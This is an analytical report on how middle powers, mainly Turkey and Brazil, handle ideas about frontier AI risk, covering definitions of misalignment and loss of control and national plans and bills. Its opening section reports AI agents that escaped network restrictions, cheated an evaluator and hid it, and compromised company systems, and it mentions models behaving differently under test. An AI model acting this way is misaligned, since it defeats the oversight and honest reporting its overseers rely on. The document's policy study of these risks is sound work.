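# How middle-power countries receive ideas about frontier AI risk

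## The risk ideas and how their reception can be traced

Frontier AI risk usually means the dangers particular to the most capable AI models. The gravest are that a model acts on goals nobody gave it, that people can no longer correct or stop it, and that it helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. The vocabulary for the risks comes largely from English-language research, and since 2023 a series of international summits has carried it to governments elsewhere. Turkey, Brazil, Indonesia, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa receive these ideas from outside, and each has to decide what to do with them in its own strategies and laws.

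Commentators often call such countries middle powers, but the term is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on which countries qualify. Some scholars consider military and material strength, while others consider regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, sometimes only for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which would exclude Kenya and Nigeria. Schwab and colleagues do not require wealth. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some power over how models developed elsewhere are used.

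That sense suits these eight countries best, though its boundaries are not sharp. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train general-purpose models. Neither has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues take from a California law. One very large training run could move a country out of the group. Until then, its government must deal with models from companies that it can neither license nor tax.

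### The Bletchley text

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments agreed a short statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They said that special risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, along with some dangerous narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" could cause serious, possibly catastrophic, harm. The governments were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

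Apart from that phrase about control, the declaration contains almost nothing on developers losing control of AI systems. The governments did not explain how alignment fails or what an issue of control would look like.

The official list has 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. It includes Turkey, Brazil, Indonesia, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the UAE. South Africa is not on it, so any trace of this vocabulary in South African documents must have come another way. The list is headed "The countries represented", which fairly describes the level of commitment, since delegations agreed a text that created no legal obligation.

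The Bletchley Declaration also covers bias, privacy, transparency, the digital divide and help for developing countries, and it lets each state classify risks according to its own circumstances. A government could therefore cite it in support of a strategy on fairness and skills with as much justification as for one on alignment.

### What the terms mean

The summit also produced a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its definitions are the closest the field has to a shared vocabulary. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike narrow AI that only plays chess or ranks search results. It defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The level of capability that counts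 as frontier rises with every major release, so a law that names today's frontier models will soon apply to models that are no longer at the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that learns from large amounts of data by self-supervision (roughly, from raw material without human labels), shows significant generality, handles a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The last condition matters most to a country that buys its AI, because a hospital's chatbot in Nairobi and a bank's assistant in São Paulo may run on the same model and inherit the same faults. Lawmakers can put a duty on whoever builds the model (a model-level rule) or on whoever deploys the chatbot (a use-level rule).

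Misalignment is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, but they don't specify whether those belong to the developer, the user, a community or all of society. It is safer to trace the idea across borders using only the core case, a system that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Otherwise every complaint that a foreign chatbot offends national values would count as a concern about misalignment.

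Training can produce misalignment in at least two ways. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment described in the 2026 report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

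Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. This is the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed.

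Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the label "misalignment" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the panel turned a failure of company oversight into a technical mystery and pushed ordinary corporate liability aside. They have a point about the remedy, and the panel itself grants that the immediate lesson is neglect of basic cybersecurity. But they dispute the framing more than the facts. A badly guarded test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to conceal what they had done. As far as the panel could establish, nobody at OpenAI intended the behaviour, which is enough to make it misalignment in the core sense.

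It is not enough for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's agents were stoppable. What the incident did supply, on the panel's reading, is the set of ingredients. The 2026 report lists three: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opening. In February its writers thought the necessary combination of capabilities beyond existing systems. By September Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was declaring in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had met in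 a real system outside the laboratory. (The two bodies share a chair, so their agreement counts for a little less than it seems to.)

All of this concerns active loss of control, where the system's own behaviour undermines oversight, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Loss of control can also be passive, which doesn't require the system to resist oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes this as a gradual process in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking the output because they trust it. Competition speeds this up, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep pace with a rival.

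Even specialists define loss of control differently. The UN panel's definition depends only on whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the loss need not be permanent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is similar; *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it as covering the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that escaped human control for an afternoon could meet both definitions but not the one in the International AI Safety Report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no common, clear definition, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the works it surveys never define control itself. The International AI Safety Report is at least a partial exception, because its glossary describes control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour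 in a desired way, including by halting it.

Experts also disagree about whether humans will lose control of AI. Some take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch problems in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the scenarios as weakly plausible but recommends continued monitoring. It also notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and weapons. Since even specialist agencies differ in their focus, a ministry in Indonesia or Nigeria that leaves out loss of control would not be unusual.

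CBRN uplift is the extra help an AI model gives to someone developing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is the most measurable of these ideas, at least in principle. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Because a realistic test could break national law or the weapons conventions, researchers usually substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help from models without safeguards. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but a would-be attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not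 rule out the danger.

### Three lookalikes

National documents describe many AI risks that resemble these but are different. Asking who could still correct the system at the moment of harm resolves most of the confusion.

In misuse, a person stays in control of the AI system and uses it to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice. CBRN uplift is also misuse by this definition, and the International AI Safety Report classifies it that way. It still belongs with the frontier risks because the danger depends on the model's capabilities, which a developer can test before release. A passage on terrorists using AI may therefore show that a government has taken up the idea of uplift, but it is not evidence that the government has taken up loss of control. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to resist shutdown.

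Bias and error are a different matter again. A recruitment tool that learned from decades of skewed hiring will treat applicants unfairly, and a chatbot may invent a court case. Both are malfunctions, and in the 2025 edition Bengio put bias and loss of control in neighbouring sections under that heading. The employer can retrain the recruitment tool, though, or throw it out. It has no tendency to prevent that. (The 2026 edition dropped bias to concentrate on risks at the frontier, so the dictionary itself has narrowed.)

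Dependence on foreign suppliers is probably the risk most easily mistaken for loss of control, because officials can use the same words for both. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's regional information centre, describes developing countries relying on technologies they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. Three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing by the 2025 report's figures. A minister who warns of losing control over AI may well mean this dependence, in which the suppliers still have control, whereas loss of control in the technical sense means that nobody does, including the supplier.

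"Systemic risk" also needs care because its meaning varies between documents. The International AI Safety Report uses it for harm that comes from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do. The EU's AI Act uses it in nearly the opposite sense, for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

### Reading a national text

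Three questions distinguish an idea that has been carried over from wording that only sounds similar. The first is whether the idea appears by name. The second is whether the text describes the mechanism, a system that itself escapes correction. The third is whether anyone has a duty because of the idea.

The Bletchley Declaration is a useful first text on which to try the three questions. It names both control and alignment but barely mentions the mechanism. The governments assigned frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluations, but included nothing to enforce it. The Declaration therefore clearly passes only one of the three questions, and a national strategy with the same result has lost nothing that was in the original text.

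An idea has been kept if both its name and its mechanism survive, reframed if the name survives with a different meaning, and dropped if neither is present. Whether anyone is obliged to act on the idea is a separate question, because a government can understand an idea well without imposing any duty. Rules on human oversight are hard to classify. A requirement that a person be able to override an AI system could address bias, passive loss of control or an agent that resists shutdown, and only the drafters' stated reason will show which they had in mind. The word "safety" can also cover different concerns. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, endorsed tests for dangerous capabilities and tied AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness.

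The questions are about documents, which are imperfect evidence of what a state knows. The same seven governments that were at Bletchley each nominated an expert to the advisory panel of the 2025 report. Turkey's nominee came from the Ministry of Industry and Technology, and the nominees of Kenya, Nigeria and the UAE also came from government departments. Somebody in or near each government had therefore seen the definitions. If a strategy from one of these countries omits loss of control, the drafters may have judged it unimportant, or they may never have spoken to their own nominee. Ignorance is also possible, but it is not the most likely explanation. It is harder to rule out for South Africa, which is on neither edition's list of nominating countries.

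The presence of a risk idea in a document can also mislead. Strategies record aspirations, and a ministry can mention catastrophic risk in one without consequence as long as no one has to comply with it. Schwab and colleagues find that definitions of general-purpose AI cluster in guidance and strategy papers, where precision matters least. A bill with penalties is better evidence of priorities than a strategy, and a law in force is better still.

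States often keep defence documents unpublished, and the UN panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain. Public evidence is especially limited on CBRN uplift because much of the relevant data is classified, above all data on states' own use of AI. If a country's civilian AI strategy doesn't mention biological weapons, readers can therefore infer very little about what its security services think of them.

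## Turkey: AI risk as a question of national autonomy

Turkey attended the Bletchley summit. Its Ministry of Industry and Technology helped write the country's first AI strategy, later coordinated the plan now in force, and supplied Turkey's adviser to the first International AI Safety Report. Yet Turkey's official AI documents contain very little about loss of control in its technical sense. The danger that recurs in them is dependence on foreign-owned AI systems, and officials' main answer is to build more AI at home.

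### A baseline from 2021

The Turkish presidency's Digital Transformation Office (CBDDO) wrote the first strategy with the ministry. CBDDO's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) came out in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT and more than two years before Bletchley. The summit vocabulary did not yet exist, so its absence from the strategy doesn't show that Turkish officials rejected it. The strategy is more useful as a record of what already concerned them when that vocabulary arrived.

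President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came closest to the frontier ideas in his foreword. He wrote that people who once struggled with nature are unknowingly turning into "individuals stuck between algorithms", and that AI systems trained on human preferences and judgements lead people to question themselves. A writer worried about passive loss of control might begin in much the same way, but Erdoğan went on to call the situation an opportunity for the nation. He also presented Turkish AI as part of a tradition running from the medieval engineer al-Jazari to the mathematician Cahit Arf, who lectured in 1959 on whether machines can think.

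The drafters were more critical of the world outside Turkey. They placed AI within the National Technology Initiative, a government programme they described as an objection to monopolisation in science and technology. They believed that making critical technologies at home would serve both prosperity and national security. They also noted that large technology companies collect data on the citizens of other countries, and that the resulting tensions had led to arguments over digital sovereignty. Turkish officials were thus worried about dependence on foreign suppliers well before governments began to talk about frontier AI.

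One of the strategy's eight AI principles, "Safety and Security", requires AI systems to be robust, stable and reliable, and requires continual evaluation of their potential risks. The rest of the principle is about access to good data. None of this addresses misalignment, because a system can reliably pursue the wrong goal, like the trained agent that kept going back to the coin's old position. The principle on responsibility comes a little closer. It calls for audit data that outsiders can use to study a system's "behavior patterns", but does not mention that this behaviour might include avoiding the audit.

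The strategy also sets out four values, whose headings closely match those in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's members adopted that November. UNESCO's principles include human oversight and determination, the one closest to loss of control. The Turkish list omits this principle, although the drafters mention mechanisms for human audit. It does have a separate principle on data sovereignty, the subject closest to national autonomy, which UNESCO covers within its principle on governance. The drafters don't explain the difference, which may be an accident of editing.

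The Turkish principles neither name loss of control nor describe how it could happen. They are also non-binding. They were expected to "act as a reference", with the detail left to later guidelines. The targets for 2025 were firmer. AI was to contribute 5 per cent of GDP and employ 50,000 people, and Turkey was to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indices.

### Seventy-one actions after Bletchley

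Turkish officials issued their next document in July 2024, less than nine months after Bletchley, so omissions from this document onward are more significant than earlier ones. It lists 71 actions, each about a sentence long and assigned to a responsible institution. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial English translation, *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024). None of the actions concerns loss of control, misalignment or weapons of mass destruction. Twenty concern training AI specialists and finding them jobs.

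About eight of the actions deal with regulating or checking AI systems. TÜBİTAK, the state research council, was to develop tools for auditing trustworthy AI and prepare guidelines on algorithmic accountability. It was also to create a "Trusted Artificial Intelligence Seal" with the Turkish Standards Institute. A separate programme would certify risk management. Each action is described in one sentence, which is too little to show which risks the auditors would look for. They could in principle have looked for a system that hides what it is doing, but nothing in the wording suggests this. The stated purpose of the seal is to audit applications and ensure that they comply with the law.

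Under one action, which resembles a model-level rule, the ministry and TÜBİTAK were to set up a committee to decide technical and ethical standards for generative AI models. The standards would apply only to models developed in Turkey. Since no Turkish developer is at the frontier, they would not cover the most capable models. For large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that other countries and global companies had already built, the officials proposed cooperation to share knowledge and experience.

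This may be reasonable, because the Turkish government has authority over a developer in Ankara and much less over one in San Francisco. But a Turkish standard of this kind could not address the risks that worried the governments at Bletchley, even if the committee had included loss of control in it.

The closest match to the Bletchley text is an action on cybersecurity, which calls for policy and legislation against new cyber threats, "especially those powered by artificial intelligence". In the Turkish version, the country's assets in cyberspace are at risk, and the threat is most naturally read as misuse, with an attacker using AI as a tool. An AI agent that broke into a Turkish network without instructions would do the same damage, and defences against misuse would probably offer some protection against it too, so there was no need to distinguish the two threats.

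The plan also includes a Turkish large language model. Officials wanted to get data for it from the other Turkic republics and then promote its use there. This would make Turkey a supplier of AI as well as a customer, at least among Turkic-speaking countries.

### The plan now in force

The third document, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2026), is the industry and technology ministry's action plan for 2026–2030. Erdoğan unveiled it at a summit in Istanbul in June 2026. Daily Sabah's *What to know about Türkiye's new AI action plan* led with at least $10 billion of mainly private investment and data centres with a capacity of at least one gigawatt. The plan has 16 actions in four groups, headed by verbs that translate roughly as notice, benefit, produce and govern.

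In his foreword, the minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, writes that AI brings structural risks and ethical tests of a kind humanity has not met before. He turns first to geopolitics, saying that the AI policies of those who dominate data and critical infrastructure are widening the technological gap between countries. He then names algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy, cyber threats, disinformation, intellectual property disputes and changes in the job market. None of these dangers requires a system that escapes human correction, although readers of the International AI Safety Report would expect a warning of unprecedented risk to lead to loss of control.

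The terms *kontrol kaybı* (loss of control), *hizalama* (alignment) and *süper zekâ* (superintelligence) do not appear in the forewords, the governance chapter or the glossary. In the glossary, Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı explains nearly forty terms, including deepfakes, GPU-hours and the water efficiency of data centres. The glossary has no entry for general-purpose AI or frontier models, but it covers large language models and what the ministry calls sectoral foundation models, which developers train on data from a single industry.

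It does have an entry for digital sovereignty, which the ministry defines as a principle for managing the data, models and computing infrastructure that critical public services, national security and strategic sectors use. The management must be open to audit and consistent with national interests, and the service must not be interrupted. This is a concern about control, in a sense, because a foreign company could switch off a service or Turkish officials could be unable to inspect it. In both cases somebody who is not Turkish remains in charge of the system.

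The title of the last of the 16 actions can be translated as "AI Safety and Test Environments". According to the ministry's summary, the action consists of assessing whether AI is trustworthy, running tests, and setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before the usual rules apply in full. The aim is to help innovative products reach the market safely. Researchers who work on misalignment would recognise "AI safety" as the name of their field, and perhaps recognise the tests, but the action's purpose is much broader and more commercial than theirs.

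The planned tests could still matter. The governance chapter requires what the ministry calls high-impact systems to undergo a technical assessment before they go live and again at major version updates. The Cyber Security Directorate will coordinate the work, with help from TÜBİTAK's AI institute. Whether a system counts as high-impact depends on its use, and the definition covers fields such as health, education, hiring, credit, biometric recognition and policing. If a hospital builds a diagnostic assistant on an American model, Turkish assessors would test the assistant. The same model used as a general office agent could be just as misaligned, but it might not be assessed unless somebody argued that it directly affected safety or welfare.

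The ministry has yet to write the standards that will determine whether the tests would find misalignment in the hospital's assistant. Measuring accuracy on sample X-rays would not reveal it, but an assessor might detect it by checking whether the system behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

The ministry pays more attention to sectoral models themselves. Each should come with a model card (a standard document on its purpose, data, limits and risks), sets of evaluations, and safety or security tests. The ministry also describes an "export-ready package" that a Turkish model needs to be accepted in foreign markets, with test results, performance documents, a legal file and a statement on environmental effects. Testing is therefore partly a way to sell models abroad. This is a respectable reason to test and may be more durable than a summit declaration, but exporters will test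 for what their customers ask about.

The ministry's measures of success have a similar slant. Under trust and regulation, it will track the use of impact assessments and model cards, the number of projects that complete a sandbox, and how long verification takes. These measure how much checking happens and how quickly, but not whether AI incidents increase.

### What the Turkish words carry

Some of the ambiguity comes from the word *güvenlik*, which means both safety and security. When the ministry promises *modellerin güvenliği*, it may mean protecting people from the models, or protecting the models from theft and sabotage. English-speaking specialists treat these as separate jobs, although a single team sometimes does both. Turkish also has *emniyet*, which is closer to safety in engineering but is better known as the name of the police.

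| Turkish term | Usual English meaning | Place in the 2026–2030 plan |
|---|---|---|
| *güvenlik* | safety, security | tests of models, national security, the name of the Cyber Security Directorate |
| *güvenilir* | trustworthy, reliable | a quality of AI systems, and of Turkey as a technology power |
| *uyum* | compliance, harmony, fit | legal compliance; the related *uyumlu* describes management consistent with national interests |
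| *egemenlik* | sovereignty | a glossary entry covering data, models and computing |
| *hizalama* | lining up; in AI research, alignment | no glossary entry |
| *kontrol kaybı* | loss of control | no glossary entry |

*Güvenlik* can mean either safety or security. The ministry has put the Cyber Security Directorate in charge of the assessments, which suggests security, but the definition of a high-impact system is based on harm to people's health, safety and rights, which suggests safety. Most likely the drafters meant both and saw no reason to choose. Not much follows from the word alone, since German *Sicherheit* has the same double meaning and German researchers still discuss misalignment.

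*Uyum* is a better example of how a word search can mislead. Some Turkish writers use it to mean AI alignment, and it appears in the plan several times. But in the ministry's sentence on *güvenlik ve uyum* it means compliance with standards, and in the definition of sovereignty its adjective describes management that suits the national interest. Neither requirement rules out a model that pursues a goal no one gave it.

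### The case for autonomy

SETA, a think tank close to the government, makes the fullest argument for the government's approach in *Türkiye's 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, published in January 2026. Despite its title, the paper deals with the Presidential Annual Program, which sets priorities for the whole government, and not with the national AI strategy.

SETA argues that middle powers are exposed to broken supply chains, sanctions and export controls, and cannot keep expanding their bureaucracies to meet the demand for public services. It describes AI as "capacity insurance" against such shocks. Software that flags suspicious customs declarations, supports doctors' decisions or predicts social needs lets the state go on working under strain. But AI offers little protection if a foreign power can cut off access to it. A state that relies on others for its data,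 models, cloud services or computing power is vulnerable at each layer, so it needs some capacity of its own. SETA calls this goal "operational sovereignty", which requires far less than making everything at home.

SETA does see dangers in AI itself. It warns that, without good governance, adopting AI could make decisions opaque or erode officials' professional expertise, and it says AI should support human judgement, not replace it. This concern is close to the passive form of loss of control. A customs officer who has forgotten how to assess a shipment without the software still has the formal authority to overrule it, but may not know when to. SETA recommends certification, risk assessment and ethical guidelines. The warning takes up a few lines in an argument for building AI into tax, customs, health, social policy and defence, which would give officials more occasions to defer to it.

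Erman Akıllı, a professor at Ankara Hacı Bayram Veli University and a researcher at SETA, took the argument further in *Here's what you need to know about Türkiye's AI roadmap* (2026), which the state broadcaster TRT World published shortly before the June launch. He fears that technological dependency will become algorithmic dependency and then "epistemic dependency". Roughly, a country first buys foreign systems, then lets them shape its decisions, and ends up relying on them for what it knows. He would keep sensitive public data out of foreign "black-box" systems unless there are strong safeguards. He also regards a Turkish language model as a strategic asset because language carries culture, memory and a national perspective.

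Akıllı isn't calling for isolation. He praises the partnership between Turkcell, a Turkish telecoms company, and Google Cloud to build the country's first very large regional data centre. Although the data centre would be in Turkey, it would run on Google's technology, so some of the dependence would remain.

Autonomy of this kind would help somewhat if the technical worry turned out to be right. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can cut the power without asking a supplier, and a country with its own AI engineers is more likely to notice odd behaviour. The Turkish definition of sovereignty also requires auditability, which is useful against both a careless foreign company and a misaligned model.

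This protection is limited, though. Misalignment comes from how developers train models, so a Turkish company using the same methods can make the same mistakes, with less money for testing. A country can also be harmed by a model it neither built nor bought, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents. Domestic models would not stop a foreign agent from entering a Turkish network. Good cyber defence would help, and it is a goal of both the Turkish plans and the frontier-risk agenda.

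Concern for national autonomy and concern about frontier AI risk differ most on defence. SETA lists autonomous platforms, coordinated drone operations and electronic warfare among the uses of AI in the 2026 programme, and Akıllı expects AI to multiply Turkey's existing strength in drones. Both treat autonomous weapons as a way to make Turkey more independent, and neither discusses the possibility that a more autonomous drone is harder for its own side to correct.

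### Other Turkish voices

The National Intelligence Academy, which is part of Turkey's intelligence service, comes closer to the technical debate in its report on AI. It warns of cultural homogenisation, excessive trust in AI and the loss of human responsibility. The first concern is similar to Akıllı's fear about language. Models trained mostly on texts from other cultures may make Turkish culture less distinctive, even when they work exactly as their developers intended.

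Excessive trust, by contrast, is one route to passive loss of control, so the intelligence academy's concern about it overlaps in substance with the frontier vocabulary, whatever the academy calls it. Loss of human responsibility, though easily confused with loss of control, concerns who answers for a decision. An official may blame an algorithm for refusing someone a benefit and still be able to reverse the refusal, so responsibility can be lost while control remains. None of the three warnings involves active loss of control.

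Turkish academics also have the vocabulary. The Turkish Academy of Sciences has published a volume with chapters on AI safety and on artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks. Drafters who wanted a Turkish account of these subjects could have found one, which makes it harder to attribute the gap in the official plans to language or ignorance.

State media covered the 2026 plan in the government's terms. TRT World's explainer relied on Akıllı alone. When the plan took effect in August, the state news agency Anadolu reported it largely in the words of Erdoğan's circular. Duyar (2026), in *Türkiye Yapay Zeka Eylem Planı'na ilişkin Cumhurbaşkanı Genelgesi Resmi Gazete'de*, quoted Erdoğan on technological sovereignty, competitiveness and trustworthy AI, and included no outside expert. Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, had carried the SETA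 essay in January, and Akıllı used the essay's phrase "capacity insurance" on TRT World in June. Much of this material came from one institution, although a reader who met the idea in a think tank's publication, a newspaper and a broadcast might take it for a consensus.

### Who has to do anything

The plan has little legal force. It came into effect on 18 August 2026 through a presidential circular, according to *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*, a note by the Turkish law firm Moroğlu Arseven. In the passage that Duyar quotes, Erdoğan asks public bodies to carry out their tasks under the plan carefully and to give it any support it needs. This creates work for ministries but places no duty on companies that train or sell models.

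Parliament's research commission on AI produced a report, which Kacır names as a source for the plan, along with a policy document from one of the president's advisory councils. Such commissions investigate and make recommendations, which become binding only through a separate law. In 2024, officials promised national regulations on developing, using and selling AI, in line with international norms. Two years later, the Ministry of Industry and Technology still left every provision that needs legal force to future legislation. The compulsory assessment of high-impact systems has therefore been promised but is not yet law, and the plan is not legally binding on anyone outside the government.

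Loss of control is most likely to enter Turkish law through European law. Akıllı expects Ankara to stay aligned with Europe without simply copying the EU's AI Act. The ministry already favours sorting AI systems by risk, with light checks for low-risk systems and thorough assessment for high-impact ones, which resembles the Act's rules on uses. If Turkey adopted only the rules on uses, developers of frontier models would have no new duties there. If it also adopted the rules on what the EU calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, loss of control would come with them, because the EU's code of practice covers it.

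The ministry intends to revise its actions every year to reflect new technology and international regulatory trends. It also intends to publish a first progress report, with an independent assessment, within twelve months. OpenAI's agents were still misbehaving when Erdoğan presented the plan in June, so the earliest the ministry could change the plan in response to those incidents is the first revision.

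## Brazil: systemic risk rewritten as harm to rights

Brazil has already drafted binding AI legislation, which Turkey left for later. Bill 2338/2023 provides for fines, a supervisory authority and duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had still not voted on it by late 2026. The bill shares one term with the frontier-risk vocabulary, "systemic risk", but Brazil's senators defined it by harm to people's rights, while EU lawmakers define it by what a model can do. Developers would therefore have to look for different things under the Brazilian bill.

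### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists to draft a law on AI. They delivered it that December, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced it as a bill in May 2023. The English version, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), includes a principle on preventing and mitigating systemic risks from intentional or unintentional uses of AI systems or from their "unforeseen effects". The jurists did not define systemic risk, and their wording was broad enough to cover risks from a misaligned model, though nothing in the surrounding text suggests that they had one in mind.

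A Senate committee then worked on the bill for more than a year. The main dispute near the end was about online speech. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reported that the government and the opposition disagreed over passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The national industry confederation, Google and Meta also resisted the bill. The rapporteur removed some passages to get a deal. The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it five days later.

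In *Complementação de Voto*, his December report as the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes reviewed the last few dozen amendments. They concern copyright, workers, internet platforms and the powers of regulators, and none of his summaries mentions misalignment or loss of control. Four of the amendments would have limited the duties on general-purpose AI to systems that the bill classifies as high-risk. Gomes rejected all four, so the bill kept its model-level rule.

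In the Chamber, a special committee took over. Its *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for the report. The day before, the committee was holding a seminar in Fortaleza, according to a summary by the legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes in *Informação Técnica*. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the text was still being drafted and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Consulting the Senate was sensible, because any changes the Chamber makes must go back there.

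In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. No vote had been reported by early December, so the bill still has no legal force.

The government has also proposed its own bill. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, described it in May as a companion to Bill 2338 that creates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The Senate text already contains a system with that name, which the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate alongside sector regulators. The government probably proposed the second bill for a constitutional reason. In Brazil only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies,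 so a company could challenge powers given to ANPD by a senator's bill. The companion bill covers who would enforce the rules, but the definition of systemic risk is in the Senate's bill.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

The Senate text defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. This definition was still in the bill in September 2025, when a civil-society organisation quoted it to the Chamber as the current wording. (Senators proposed more amendments on the day of the final vote, so other articles may differ in detail from the committee's version, which is the one described here.)

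The EU's AI Act, also published in Portuguese (União Europeia, 2024), bases its definition of systemic risk on the model's capabilities. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission (Comissão Europeia) explains the term more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Brazilian definition covers only harm to fundamental rights.

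The preamble to the EU Act also gives examples of systemic risk. It repeats the Bletchley phrase on control and alignment, and it mentions weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. The Brazilian definition has no such examples. Its drafters very likely knew the European definition, since the EU Act was finished months before the Senate voted and Brazil's definition of general-purpose AI is close to the European one. Gomes does not explain in his December report why Brazil defines systemic risk differently.

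An older Brazilian argument about social media may be part of the explanation. A note by IDP (2023), a Brazilian law school, lists the duties that a bill on disinformation would have placed on platforms, including one to analyse and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Digital Services Act places a similar duty on very large platforms, and there the term covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or elections. Brazilian lawyers who had worked on platforms would therefore have known *risco sistêmico* as a term about rights and public debate before they met it in a text about frontier models. This is a guess about how the drafters reasoned, but it fits the wording well.

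The word "systemic" has since acquired another use. Vilanova (2026) reports in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* that in November 2026 deputies were negotiating a competition bill with new obligations for companies of "systemic relevance". The concern in that bill is the power of large digital platforms.

### What a developer would have to do

| | EU AI Act | Brazilian Senate text |
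|---|---|---|
| What makes a model systemic | capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | potential effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights |
| How it is identified | the developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate models itself | the developer makes a preliminary assessment |
| Testing | evaluations, including adversarial tests | documented tests and analyses, where appropriate and technically feasible |
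| Risks found | assess and mitigate | manage foreseeable risks and document those that remain |
| Protecting the model | cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | a general duty to keep systems secure |

Suppose a developer's new model can give a beginner real help in growing a dangerous virus. In the EU, the model would probably already count as posing systemic risk because of its general capabilities. The developer would have to test it adversarially, reduce the risk and protect the model from theft.

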